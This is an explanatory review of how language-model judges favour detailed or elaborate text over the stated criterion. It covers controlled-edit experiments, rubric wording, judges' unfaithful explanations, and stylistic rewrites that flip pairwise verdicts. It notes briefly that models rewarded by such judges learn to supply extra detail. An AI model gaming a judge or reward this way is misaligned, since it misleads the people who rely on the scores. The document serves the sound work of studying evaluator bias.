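# Bias toward level of detail in language-model judges

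## Judges, criteria and level of detail

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores a text, or chooses between texts, according to a criterion such as fluency, relevance, factual accuracy or adherence to a format. Developers use judges where no simple program can check the answer and human graders would take too long. A judge has a bias toward level of detail when its verdicts depend on how specific and full a text is, even though the criterion concerns something else. For instance, a judge asked only about grammar may give a higher score to whichever of two grammatically flawless sentences contains more facts.

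Much of current practice goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, most of them open-ended, and had GPT-4 and other models pick the better of two chatbot replies. GPT-4's choices matched human votes more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans matched one another. Model judges are also cheaper and faster than human experts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that 19,500 pairwise judgments cost under seven dollars and took less than an hour. They estimated that the same work would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days with human experts.

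The uses of language-model judges have since spread. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three: measuring how well a model performs, improving a model through rewards or feedback during training, and labelling or generating data. A judge's preferences therefore affect training as well as scores, and a model rewarded for extra detail can learn to supply it.

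Many judges work from a rubric, a written set of criteria that often describes each score level. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran several judges on the same rubrics and compared the verdicts with human labels. On all seven of their data sets with ordered score levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the humans. Noise in the human labels could also produce that pattern. Still, a preference that every judge shares doesn't cause disagreement between them, so running a second judge is a weak check for bias toward detail.

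### One text or two

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one text, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two texts and picks the better one, usually with a tie allowed. Either format can include a reference answer to check against.

Comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, or 45 for 10 models and 4,950 for 100. Scoring each answer on its own avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss small differences between answers and shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts, in turn, can depend on which answer comes first. The usual precaution is to run each comparison twice with the order swapped, and to count a win only when the same answer wins both times.

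To get from pairwise verdicts to a ranking, evaluators fit a strength θ to each model. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, set out the most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Two equally good models have equal θ, and each wins half of the comparisons between them. Suppose one writes more detailed answers and the judge favors detail, raising that model's share of wins to 60 percent. The fitted gap in θ becomes ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if the model had won 60 percent of the comparisons by giving better answers, so the ranking alone can't show which explanation is correct.

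A judge's results in the two formats can also disagree. Feng and colleagues checked whether the answer that a judge scored higher when grading each answer separately also won when the judge compared the two directly. For GPT-5-Chat, it did in 77.7 percent of cases when the answers came from models of very different ability, but in only 41.5 percent when a single model wrote them all. A bias found in one format may therefore be missing from the other.

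### Words, padding, facts and false facts

Fuller answers tend to be longer, longer answers tend to contain more filler, and a confident wrong answer can contain as many dates and numbers as a right one. An experiment on detail therefore has to separate the effect of detail from the effects of length, filler and correctness. Suppose today is Friday and a committee will meet on Tuesday at noon in Room 204.

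| Sentence | Words | Added to the first version |
|---|---|---|
| The committee will meet next week. | 6 | (starting point) |
| The committee will meet next week, which is to say in the week that follows this one. | 17 | nothing |
| The committee meets Tuesday at noon. | 6 | true day and hour |
| The committee will meet on Tuesday at noon in Room 204. | 11 | true day, hour and room |
| The committee will meet on Thursday at nine in Room 310. | 11 | false day, hour and room |

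Padding means extra words that add no information, and the padded sentence here is the longest and one of the least informative. "The committee meets Tuesday at noon" is exactly as long as the vague version but contains much more information, so correcting for word count would not remove a preference for it. The Thursday sentence is false, but it has the same length and form as the one that names Room 204, and only a judge with access to the committee's calendar could tell.

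Level of detail means how specific a text's content is and how much content there is. It differs from word count, and a detailed text can still be wrong. Verbosity bias, the preference for longer answers regardless of merit, concerns length rather than detail. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found this bias weaker but still present in stronger judges.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) builds part of this separation into a test set. In 50 pairs, one answer is an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should call a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer is a mechanical truncation of the other, and the judge should prefer the complete one because truncation removes content. An expansion to 2.8 times the length could easily add a new fact, though, and then a tie would no longer be the correct verdict.

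### Criterion independence

Write J(x, c) for the verdict that a judge gives text x on criterion c. The judge has criterion independence if

J(x, c) = J(x′, c)

whenever x and x′ differ only in a way that leaves the correct verdict on criterion c unchanged. In words, a verdict on one quality should stay put when only something irrelevant to that quality changes.

The definition follows *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which sorts edits by their effect on the correct verdict, regardless of size. Changing two words can alter what a claim covers, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its claim unchanged. Relevance also depends on the criterion. Making a text more formal matters when judging its tone, but not when judging whether its claims fit the evidence.

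Whether a preference for detail counts as a bias depends on the criterion. For example, "The committee will meet next week" and "The committee will meet next week, on Tuesday at noon in Room 204" are both grammatical, so a pairwise judge of grammar should call a tie and a pointwise judge of grammar should give both the same score. If the vague sentence gets a 7 and the specific one a 9, the scores depend on level of detail when they shouldn't, whichever score is the fair one. If the criterion is usefulness instead, the judge may well be right to prefer the specific sentence, because someone who plans to attend needs to know the room. Someone who only wants to know how busy next week looks may not care about the room.

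Some prompts forbid ties, including the one in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which trains judges to reason before they choose. Under such a prompt, a judge comparing the grammar of two flawless sentences must still pick one. A single pick doesn't show bias, and an even split over many pairs would be harmless, but a consistent preference for the more detailed sentence would be a problem.

Experimenters often report a flip rate, the share of verdicts that change after a controlled edit. When the edit is irrelevant to the criterion, the ideal flip rate is zero, but a judge that gives every text a 7 also has a flip rate of zero. Chen and colleagues therefore also require the verdict to change when an edit changes the correct verdict. A prompt is little improvement if it removes the bias toward detail by making the judge insensitive to all edits.

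In psychology, scores for different qualities have discriminant validity if they measure different things. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) applies this idea to rubrics, citing Campbell and Fiske's 1959 work. If a judge's grammar scores always rise and fall with its usefulness scores, it may be measuring one thing under two names. Chehbouni and colleagues say language-model judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. But correlation alone can't show that a judge conflates criteria, because strong writers tend to be strong in several respects at once. For that reason, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, does not treat raw correlations between traits as evidence of rater error. A controlled edit avoids this problem because the experimenter holds the grammar fixed and changes only the level of detail.

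None of this works unless someone has defined the criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how papers that use SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, present "fluency" to judges. The original instructions to human annotators limited it to whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later prompt left fluency undefined and had the judge choose the summary that was "more fluent relative to the passage". That wording could be read as allowing a judge to reward a summary for covering more of the passage. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask anyone who uses a judge to document each criterion, its source and how they validated it.

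### When detail is part of the question

Many graders rightly want detail. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of how students evaluate chatbot answers, found that they checked both whether an answer was correct and whether it had enough specifics and examples for the assignment.

A judge can also be applying its criteria correctly when it gives a more detailed text a lower score. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question-answering systems in companies, scores relevance as the number of statements that help answer the question divided by the total number of statements. An answer with only two statements, both relevant, scores 1, but adding three true statements that don't help answer the question lowers the score to 0.4.

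The standard MT-Bench prompt for pairwise comparison, written by Zheng and colleagues, lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors for the judge to consider. A few lines later, it includes the instruction "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The judge therefore has to reward detail but ignore length, even though more detailed answers are usually longer. The pointwise prompt lists the same six factors but has no instruction about length. The special prompts for mathematics questions list only correctness and helpfulness.

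This wording is still in use. In late 2025, Feng and colleagues used the same six factors in their main experiment, on thirteen models that included GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A pairwise prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) puts faithful execution of the user's instruction first and lists "level of detail" among the factors to consider next. *Reward Reasoning Model* reproduces a grading prompt that treats detail as a separate criterion, with four levels from "Very Detailed" to "Not Detailed".

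A judge that favours the fuller answer under prompts like these is following instructions, so the preference is not by itself a failure of independence. To show bias, an experimenter has to either show that the preference goes further than the instructions allow, which is hard, or pick a criterion to which detail is irrelevant. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) attempts the second. Its relevance prompt tells the judge to ignore creativity, to ignore length and factual accuracy unless the user's request emphasised them, and to call a tie if both responses fully satisfy the request. Whether judges obey such exclusions has to be tested.

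A judge's own explanation is poor evidence that level of detail decided its verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It chose the first answer and described it as more detailed. When they swapped the order, it chose the other answer, which now came first, and described that one as more detailed. The two explanations can't both be right, and the verdict changed because of the order.

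### Three candidate explanations

Why would a judge reward detail when the criterion has nothing to do with it? There are three main candidates.

- **Spillover.** A general impression of the text colours the score for each separate quality, an effect that psychologists call halo when human raters show it.
- **Training.** Human choices taught the judge that detail signals quality, either directly or through a preference model, which is a model trained to predict which response people will prefer.
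- **Comparison.** Seeing two texts side by side magnifies whatever differs between them, so when the grammar is equal and the detail is not, detail is what remains to choose on.

Each explanation has some indirect support. Rao and Callison-Burch make judging one criterion at a time their main method, citing earlier work that recommends it as a guard against halo. On training, Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only surface form could reproduce 67.4 percent of MT-Bench's human votes, so there is a shortcut for judges to learn, although good answers may also differ in form from bad ones. On comparison, Feng and colleagues suspected that judges shift their criteria from pair to pair. When they had the judge write its criteria once per question and keep them for every pair, the rate at which verdicts changed with answer order fell by 16.1 percent. That experiment measured consistency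 in general and did not isolate the effect of detail.

All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. Spillover should weaken when the judge sees one criterion at a time because, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues, each criterion added to a rubric creates new ways for the criteria to interfere with one another. An effect of comparison should shrink when the judge scores each text alone. A bias learned in training should persist under both changes and also appear in preference models, which often receive no written criteria.

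## Summaries edited to be vaguer or more detailed

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first experiments on whether judges can keep criteria separate. (NLG is natural language generation, the automatic writing of text.) In one of its many comparisons, judges scored the fluency of a good summary and of a copy with vaguer words in place of specific ones. The two scores should match if the copy's sentences are still well formed. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open 13-billion-parameter model that its developers trained on 100,000 evaluations from GPT-4. The two OpenAI models date from November 2023, so the exact numbers describe an old generation of judges. Later studies have taken up two questions the experiment raised, whether a fuller definition of the criterion helps and how far to trust a judge's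 explanation of its own score.

### Scores that follow the wrong quality

An odd result on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, prompted the experiment. Human experts had scored each summary for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the article. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the same four qualities, averaging 20 runs per score.

GPT-3.5's fluency scores correlated more strongly with the experts' coherence scores (0.59) than with their fluency scores (0.41). Its fluency and coherence scores correlated with each other at 0.80, while the experts' correlated at only 0.38. GPT-4's scores matched the experts' better overall, with an average correlation of 0.63 across the four qualities, compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5, but its scores for different qualities seemed even less distinct from one another.

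Some of this can be explained without bias. Averaging 20 runs reduces random noise, which makes the scores correlate more strongly with one another. If most of the summaries are about equally fluent, the human fluency scores vary little, so any judge's scores are likely to correlate weakly with them. Controlled edits avoid both problems.

### Eleven criteria and eighteen edits

Hu and colleagues reviewed about 300 papers, picked out eleven common criteria and arranged them in a tree, because some criteria contain others. Readability includes fluency, coherence and simplicity, and fluency includes grammaticality. Faithfulness to the source includes non-contradiction and non-hallucination, which means adding nothing that can't be confirmed from the source. An edit that breaks the grammar should therefore lower the scores for grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality, but not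 change the other seven.

They then assembled 1,000 texts, consisting of 200 news summaries, 200 summaries of dialogues, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables. Damage is hard to see in a text that is already bad, so they used GPT-4 to write or polish all of the texts except the dialogue summaries, which people had written. They edited each text in 18 ways, each targeting one criterion. They made four of the edits with simple rules, such as misspelling words or deleting a sentence, and used GPT-4 for the other 14, giving it ten handwritten examples of each.

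The judges scored every text on its own, from 1 to 5, on one criterion at a time. They also saw the source, and they wrote an analysis before giving the score. The result for an edit p and a criterion c is the average drop in score:

Δ(p, c) = (1/N) Σₖ [J(xₖ, c) − J(p(xₖ), c)]

Here xₖ is an original text, p(xₖ) is its edited version, J is the judge's score and N is the number of texts. To pass, a judge needs a Δ clearly above zero for combinations of edit and criterion where the edit damages the quality being scored, and a Δ of zero where the edit is irrelevant to that quality. The second requirement is criterion independence stated as an average.

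Whether an edit is irrelevant to a criterion is partly a matter of opinion, so 40 human annotators compared original and edited texts. The 11 criteria and 18 edits make 198 combinations. The annotators' pooled votes matched the expected result in 94.4 percent of these when they had the fullest definitions, and in 76.8 percent when they had little more than the criterion's name. The check covered only four of the 1,000 originals, so it is better evidence for the design of the edits than for the quality of each edited text.

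### What happened when the detail changed

Five of the edits change the level of detail. One original text summarizes a chat in which Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian tells him that other brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung would be cheaper, and Josh plans to call Brian after work.

Three edits make a summary less informative. The first replaces words with more general ones, so "tablet" becomes "device" and "call" becomes "contact". Abbreviation shortens the whole summary, while sentence deletion removes only one sentence, here the one about the call. Two other edits add details that the source doesn't support. One adds them to existing sentences, saying that Brian has long experience of reviewing gadgets and that the call will be at about 6 PM. The other adds a closing sentence about what Josh hopes to learn.

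The table gives the average drop in score under the fullest definitions, in the order GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 / Prometheus. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general words | 0.29 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.18 / 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.23 / 0.20 / 0.81 | 0.16 / 0.78 / 0.95 |
| Abbreviation | −0.03 / 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.01 / 0.40 / 0.54 | −0.05 / 0.00 / 0.41 | 0.04 / 0.62 / 0.55 |
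| Sentence deletion | 0.05 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.09 / 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.37 | 0.11 / 0.83 / 0.60 |
| Unsupported detail within sentences | 0.27 / 0.83 / −0.08 | 0.22 / 0.85 / −0.22 | 0.41 / 0.11 / −0.01 | 0.23 / 0.91 / −0.03 |
| Unsupported closing sentence | 0.03 / 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.61 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.59 / 0.18 |

When a text is edited to use vaguer words, GPT-4 and Prometheus both lower its fluency score by about three quarters of a point. GPT-4 lowers the informativeness score, which the edit was meant to reduce, by almost the same amount. The edit barely changes the length of the text, so a preference for longer summaries can't explain the drop in fluency. Clumsy wording might explain part of it. In the edited chat summary, the Samsung tablet becomes a "Korean-brand device", which a judge could fairly mark down for fluency.

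Sentence deletion doesn't have this problem, because the study defines fluency as a quality of individual sentences and deletion leaves the remaining sentences unchanged. GPT-4 still took off 0.40 points and Prometheus 0.30. Deletion does shorten the text, so length could explain the drop. The two edits have different flaws but lead to the same result, so they are more convincing together than either is alone. The abbreviated texts are weaker evidence because they can contain poor English, as in the example where Josh "doesn't decide the brand".

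Most of GPT-3.5's fluency scores hardly changed, but this doesn't show that it can ignore detail when the criterion calls for that, because its informativeness scores hardly changed either. Removing detail lowered them by at most 0.16, even though informativeness is the only criterion in the table on which the loss should count.

GPT-4's grammaticality scores are better evidence that it judges grammaticality and informativeness independently. Deleting a sentence lowered its grammaticality scores by only 0.01 and abbreviation left them unchanged, although both edits changed its informativeness scores. Prometheus did not keep the two criteria separate, and lowered its grammaticality scores by 0.81 points when an edit made the words more general.

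GPT-4 does not seem to favor detail as such. Adding unsupported detail within the sentences lowered GPT-4's fluency scores by 0.83 and its coherence scores by 0.85. Some of the fluency penalty may be fair, because the additions make sentences more complicated and the fullest definition of fluency treats complex syntax as a fault. However, the extra closing sentence does not change the earlier sentences, and it still lowered fluency scores by 0.55.

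A better explanation is that GPT-4 penalized the summary for being unfaithful to its source, whichever criterion it was scoring. Its fluency scores fell by 3.65 points when an edit made the text contradict the source, compared with 3.31 for spelling mistakes. Missing detail would then be one of several faults that lower GPT-4's overall judgment of a summary, and therefore its fluency score.

Prometheus comes closer to simply preferring detail. Removing detail lowered its scores, while adding unsupported detail within sentences raised its coherence score by 0.22 and its fluency score by 0.08. These increases are small, and adding an unsupported closing sentence slightly lowered both scores.

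The design also makes a reward for detail hard to detect. On a scale with a maximum of 5, GPT-3.5 gave the original texts averages between 4.82 and 4.96 on all eleven criteria, and GPT-4 gave them 4.72 for both fluency and coherence, so these scores had almost no room to rise. Prometheus had more room, starting from 3.84 on coherence. Also, none of the 18 edits adds true detail from the source. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether judges penalize vagueness under the wrong criterion, but it tests poorly whether they reward extra facts. A better test of that would start with middling summaries and add facts from the source.

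Each judge saw one text and one criterion at a time, so neither a side-by-side comparison nor a second criterion in the same prompt can have caused these effects. This is evidence that comparison isn't the whole explanation and that separating the criteria isn't enough to stop spillover. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 no criterion at all, it still took off 2.43 points for contradicting the source. The judge apparently applies its own standard of quality, which a named criterion only adjusts.

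### Whether a fuller definition helps

If a judge applies its own standard of quality, a more precise definition of the criterion might correct this. Hu and colleagues wrote five kinds of description for each criterion. The most basic does little more than name the criterion, as in "whether the target is fluent". A simplified version gives a short definition, and the default gives a more careful one. A detailed version adds typical faults to look for, and the last describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. They also collected wordings from published papers, which brought the total to 80 descriptions.

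With GPT-3.5, the five kinds of criterion description gave similar results, with any two correlating at 0.97 or higher. Fuller descriptions separated the criteria somewhat. The results for fluency and informativeness correlated at 0.84 when the criteria were only named and at 0.72 when they were defined in detail. But irrelevant edits still changed the scores, and Hu and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 probably relies more on a criterion's name than on its definition.

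GPT-4's results for grammaticality are more encouraging. Three of the five descriptions given to the judge include the instruction to assess grammar "regardless of its content and meaning", and the other two omit that phrase.

| Description of grammaticality | Excludes content? | Drop for vaguer words | Drop for unsupported detail | Drop for contradicting the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | no | 0.34 | 0.31 | 2.53 |
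| Simplified | no | 0.26 | 0.29 | 2.10 |
| Default | yes | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.27 |
| Detailed | yes | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.29 |
| Score by score | yes | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

All three drops should be zero, and all three are smaller when the description excludes content. The descriptions also differ in other ways, so the exclusion may not be the only cause. GPT-3.5 doesn't show the same improvement. Its drop for contradicting the source stayed between 2.78 and 3.01 under all five descriptions.

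The name of a criterion also affects GPT-4's scores. One wording from the literature calls the criterion "Correctness" but defines it as whether there are grammatical errors. With that wording, GPT-4 took off 3.47 points for contradicting the source and 0.75 for unsupported detail, far more than with any description in the table. "Correctness" normally suggests truth, and the definition didn't stop GPT-4 from applying that meaning.

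A more detailed definition of fluency slightly increased GPT-4's penalty for a deleted sentence, from 0.25 with the bare name to 0.40. The detailed definition mentions "clear meanings" and "missing components", and a judge could read either phrase as asking it to assess content. The penalty fell to 0.13 with a borrowed definition that limited fluency to grammatical correctness. A narrow definition therefore seems to help more than a long one, at least when the judge is capable of following it.

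Other remedies were less effective. Telling the judge to rely solely on the given criterion brought small and unstable gains. Hu and colleagues also had judges list specific faults and their severity before scoring, check their own evaluations for departures from the criterion and revise them, or read the definitions of the other criteria first. Each method helped to some degree, but none had a consistently large effect.

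In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues measured how closely judges' scores matched human scores when the prompts varied in detail. They used 34 criteria from eight data sets and gave judges one of three prompts: a generic request to rate quality, the name of a criterion, or a full rubric that defined the criterion and described each score. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with the human scores was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the full rubric, so nearly all of the gain came from naming the criterion. The rubric helped more with unusual criteria, such as how engaging a story is, and some smaller models also benefited from it.

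Averaged over the judges, the correlation with human fluency scores was 0.310 with the generic prompt, 0.314 when the prompt named fluency and 0.312 when it included the rubric. Asking about fluency therefore brought the judges' scores no closer to the human fluency scores than asking about quality in general. Judges that give their general impression whatever the question would produce this result, but different sets of scores can also happen to correlate equally well with the human scores. Agreement with humans is also an indirect measure of bias toward detail. A rubric could stop a judge from rewarding detail without changing the correlation much if detailed texts in the data set also tend to be the fluent ones.

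*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with prompts of three lengths. The shortest prompt gave a minimal instruction, and the longest added explicit principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Prompt length made almost no difference to how well the judges agreed with humans on how positive or negative a sentence is. Longer prompts slightly improved agreement on toxicity, which people agree on less.

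The judges also had to decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions were right, with the correct answer supplied. They were 96.5 percent accurate on average, and prompt length barely affected their accuracy but did affect the kind of mistake they made. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3 percent of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4 percent with the longest. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not edit texts to test whether judges score each criterion independently, and their longer prompts added examples and procedures as well as definitions. Their comparison therefore does not show whether current judges still lower a fluency score when a summary becomes vaguer.

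### Reading the judge's explanation

An easier way to look for confusion between criteria than editing thousands of texts is to read the judge's explanation and mark every remark about a quality it wasn't asked to rate. Hu and colleagues did this after they saw the SummEval correlations. In their example, GPT-3.5 had to rate only the fluency of a dialogue summary, but its analysis also commented on coherence and content. Such remarks suggest which quality is interfering. The method would be reliable if explanations included everything that affected the score and nothing else.

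Judges' explanations often leave out what affected their verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers with invented labels, such as one dating an answer to 1950 and the other to 2025. They then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On explanatory answers to everyday questions from Reddit, the swap shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 30 percentage points, toward the supposedly newer answer. None of its stated reasons mentioned the date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's rate shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either.

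Some judges mentioned the date more often in their explanations, but not consistently. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 57 percent of its explanations on the Reddit questions and 5 percent on creative writing, although the labels influenced its choices about equally in both (32 and 29 points).

Marioriyad and colleagues varied dates rather than level of detail, so their result may not carry over directly. Few judges would justify a verdict by citing a label, but they may cite thoroughness more freely because it sounds like a respectable reason. However, a judge that has to comment on fluency could present its preference for the more detailed summary as praise for how smoothly it reads. The experiment doesn't show how often either happens.

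A judge may also make the opposite error and mention something that had little to do with its score. *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek, 2025) studied judges that write their explanation before their score. Three open models listed the errors in a text, with a comment and a severity from 1 to 5 for each, and then gave a score. The researchers altered the list and had the model produce the score again. If the list determines the score, a list that describes a worse text should lead to a lower score.

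Changing a judge's list of errors often didn't change its score. In one test, researchers added a false error that covered the entire text, with maximum severity and a comment that it completely compromised the text's quality. More than 56 percent of the scores for stories and at least 29 percent of those for news summaries stayed the same. A judge may be right to ignore a false error, so this test may make the explanations look less relevant than they are. But changes to the model's own list also had limited effects. In an analysis of one judge's scores for factual consistency, removing all but one of the listed errors changed only about a third of the scores. Rewriting the comments to sound harsher or milder generally affected scores more than changing the severity numbers did, so the explanations do have some influence.

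If a judge's explanation of a fluency score mentions missing detail, the score is therefore worth investigating, but the judge may be biased even if the explanation doesn't mention it. The direct way to check is to restore the specific words without changing the sentence structure and have the judge score the fluency again.

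## Answers graded only on format

Hu and colleagues needed human annotators to decide which edits were irrelevant to a criterion. A short program can do this for many formatting rules by counting paragraphs or searching for a keyword. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested judges on such rules. They told each judge to assess only whether an answer followed its formatting instructions, then changed the answer's style while trying to leave the formatting intact. They ran the test both pointwise and pairwise, so the results also help show whether side-by-side comparison causes the bias.

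They call this failure distracted evaluation. The judge has a well-defined criterion, but its verdict still changes with a feature irrelevant to that criterion, which violates criterion independence.

### Same rules, different style

The test set has 400 prompts adapted from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check. Each prompt combines a question with three formatting rules. In one prompt, the question is whether the Arctic is very cold for most of the year, and the rules require bullet points, more than five capitalized words, and no use of "yes" or "no". GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules, which string checks confirmed, and then rewrote the answers in three styles.

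The assertive version sounds confident and authoritative, and the sycophantic version flatters the user. The MT-Bench request for a prolix version specified "dense and intellectually elevated" language, with technical terms and intricate syntax, as if one expert were writing for another. The IFEval request was almost identical. All the requests included an instruction not to change facts and figures.

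The prolix style comes closest to testing level of detail, but it tests elaboration more than added facts. In the original answer, the Arctic "experiences EXTREMELY COLD weather conditions". In the prolix one, it is "subject to EXTREMELY COLD climatic conditions that persist with marked consistency". The longer wording adds almost no information. A judge that scores the prolix answer higher is rewarding the appearance of detail, and may or may not also reward added information.

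The rewriting sometimes introduced errors. The assertive Arctic answer says "this is no place for the faint of heart", which breaks the rule against using "no", and it mentions winds that the original didn't. The prolix version follows all three rules. A tie is the wrong verdict for any pair that contains such an error, but one example isn't enough to tell how common these errors are.

### Ties on matched answers

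The judges scored each answer from 1 to 7 under the pointwise prompt, and chose one of two answers or called a tie under the pairwise prompt. Both prompts included instructions to check the formatting rules one by one and ignore length. The table shows how often the judges tied two answers that followed the rules equally well.

| Judge | Ties in pairwise judging | Ties in pointwise scoring |
|---|---|---|
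| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The pairwise judges almost never chose a tie, even though a tie was the correct answer. They also chose the rewrites more often than the originals, which did more harm than an even split would have. The smaller judges often favored the wordy answers, while the larger ones favored the assertive style most. The instruction to ignore length didn't prevent this, perhaps because it didn't mention vocabulary or tone.

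Some of the gap in the table comes from how Tripathi and colleagues counted ties. They ran each pair in both orders and combined the judge's probabilities for its three options, so a pair was tied only if "tie" had the highest combined probability. The usual rule, which counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, would have raised the pairwise figures.

A judge that barely distinguishes between answers can also produce a high rate of pointwise ties. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), for example, many models gave every reply the same pointwise score. To rule out this explanation, Tripathi and colleagues also wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules. Judges in both formats could usually tell the compliant answer from the faulty one, especially when the faulty one broke several.

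Tripathi and colleagues then made the faulty answers more assertive. With Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B as judges, pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the faulty answer broke only one or two rules. Pointwise accuracy stayed about the same, so pointwise scores do respond to formatting. They ran this part only with the assertive style, so the results don't show whether prolix wording can also make up for a broken rule.

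### Flipped verdicts on MT-Bench

For a more natural test, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, and the judge compared the pair again. The verdict counted as flipped if the rewritten answer won.

| Style of the rewritten answer | Pairwise verdicts flipped | Pointwise verdicts flipped |
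|---|---|---|
| Prolix | 35.2% | 9.25% |
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Sycophantic | 34.9% | 9.7% |

These are averages over the four judges. For wordy rewrites, the pairwise rate ranged from 31 to 39 percent and the pointwise rate from 8 to 12 percent.

No program can check which of two open-ended answers is better, so this test has no ground truth. The 35 percent is therefore how often a judge changes its first verdict, which may itself have been wrong, and can't be read as an error rate. In one example, the user asks how many people boarded a bus at the terminal. The correct number is 38, but the original answer gives 15, and the prolix version rewords this as "the initial embarkation at the terminal comprised 15 individuals". Switching to this answer because of its wording is a mistake if the competing answer is right, but if both answers are wrong, neither verdict is clearly better.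 On a question about writing or science, a more expert tone may improve the answer.

The three styles also produced almost the same flip rate, which is odd given how different they are. The flips may come partly from something the rewrites share, such as the polish of a newer model's prose. Having o3-mini paraphrase the losing answers in a neutral style would have tested this.

Some verdicts also change when the answers stay the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority verdict. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a 10-point scale. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and used a setting that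 makes outputs vary, so we can't simply subtract the 13.6 percent from the 35 percent. But the result suggests that when two answers are close, a small influence in either direction can decide the verdict.

### Magnified differences or a coarse scale

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the analogy of a job interview to explain why a comparison would magnify an irrelevant difference. An interviewer has to choose between Alice and Bob for a research engineer job. Bob may have the stronger technical skills, but Alice speaks more fluently, and the difference in fluency is easier to notice. An interviewer who met only Alice would have nobody to compare her fluency with, and might pay more attention to what the job requires. The paper also cites psychological research from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by relying on limited information.

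There is a less interesting explanation, which is that pointwise scores are too coarse to show the bias. Let f(x) be how well answer x follows the formatting rules and e(x) how elaborate it is. Suppose a pointwise judge's score, before rounding, is

S(x) = a·f(x) + b·e(x)

and that a pairwise judge picks answer A over answer B when

a·[f(A) − f(B)] + b′·[e(A) − e(B)] > 0.

If both answers follow all the rules, the first term is zero, and elaboration decides the pairwise verdict however small b′ is. In pointwise scoring, the same small weight might change the score by less than one step on the scale, and rounding would remove the change. The two formats could then give very different results even if b and b′ were equal. Comparison magnifies the difference only if b′ is larger than b.

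This is plausible given the scoring method that Tripathi and colleagues used. They computed each pointwise score as an average of the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. Two such averages are rarely exactly equal, yet the researchers report identical scores for 85 to 93 percent of the pairs. They probably rounded the scores, but they don't say so. If they rounded to whole numbers, an original that scored 6.6 and a rewrite that scored 7.0 would count as a tie.

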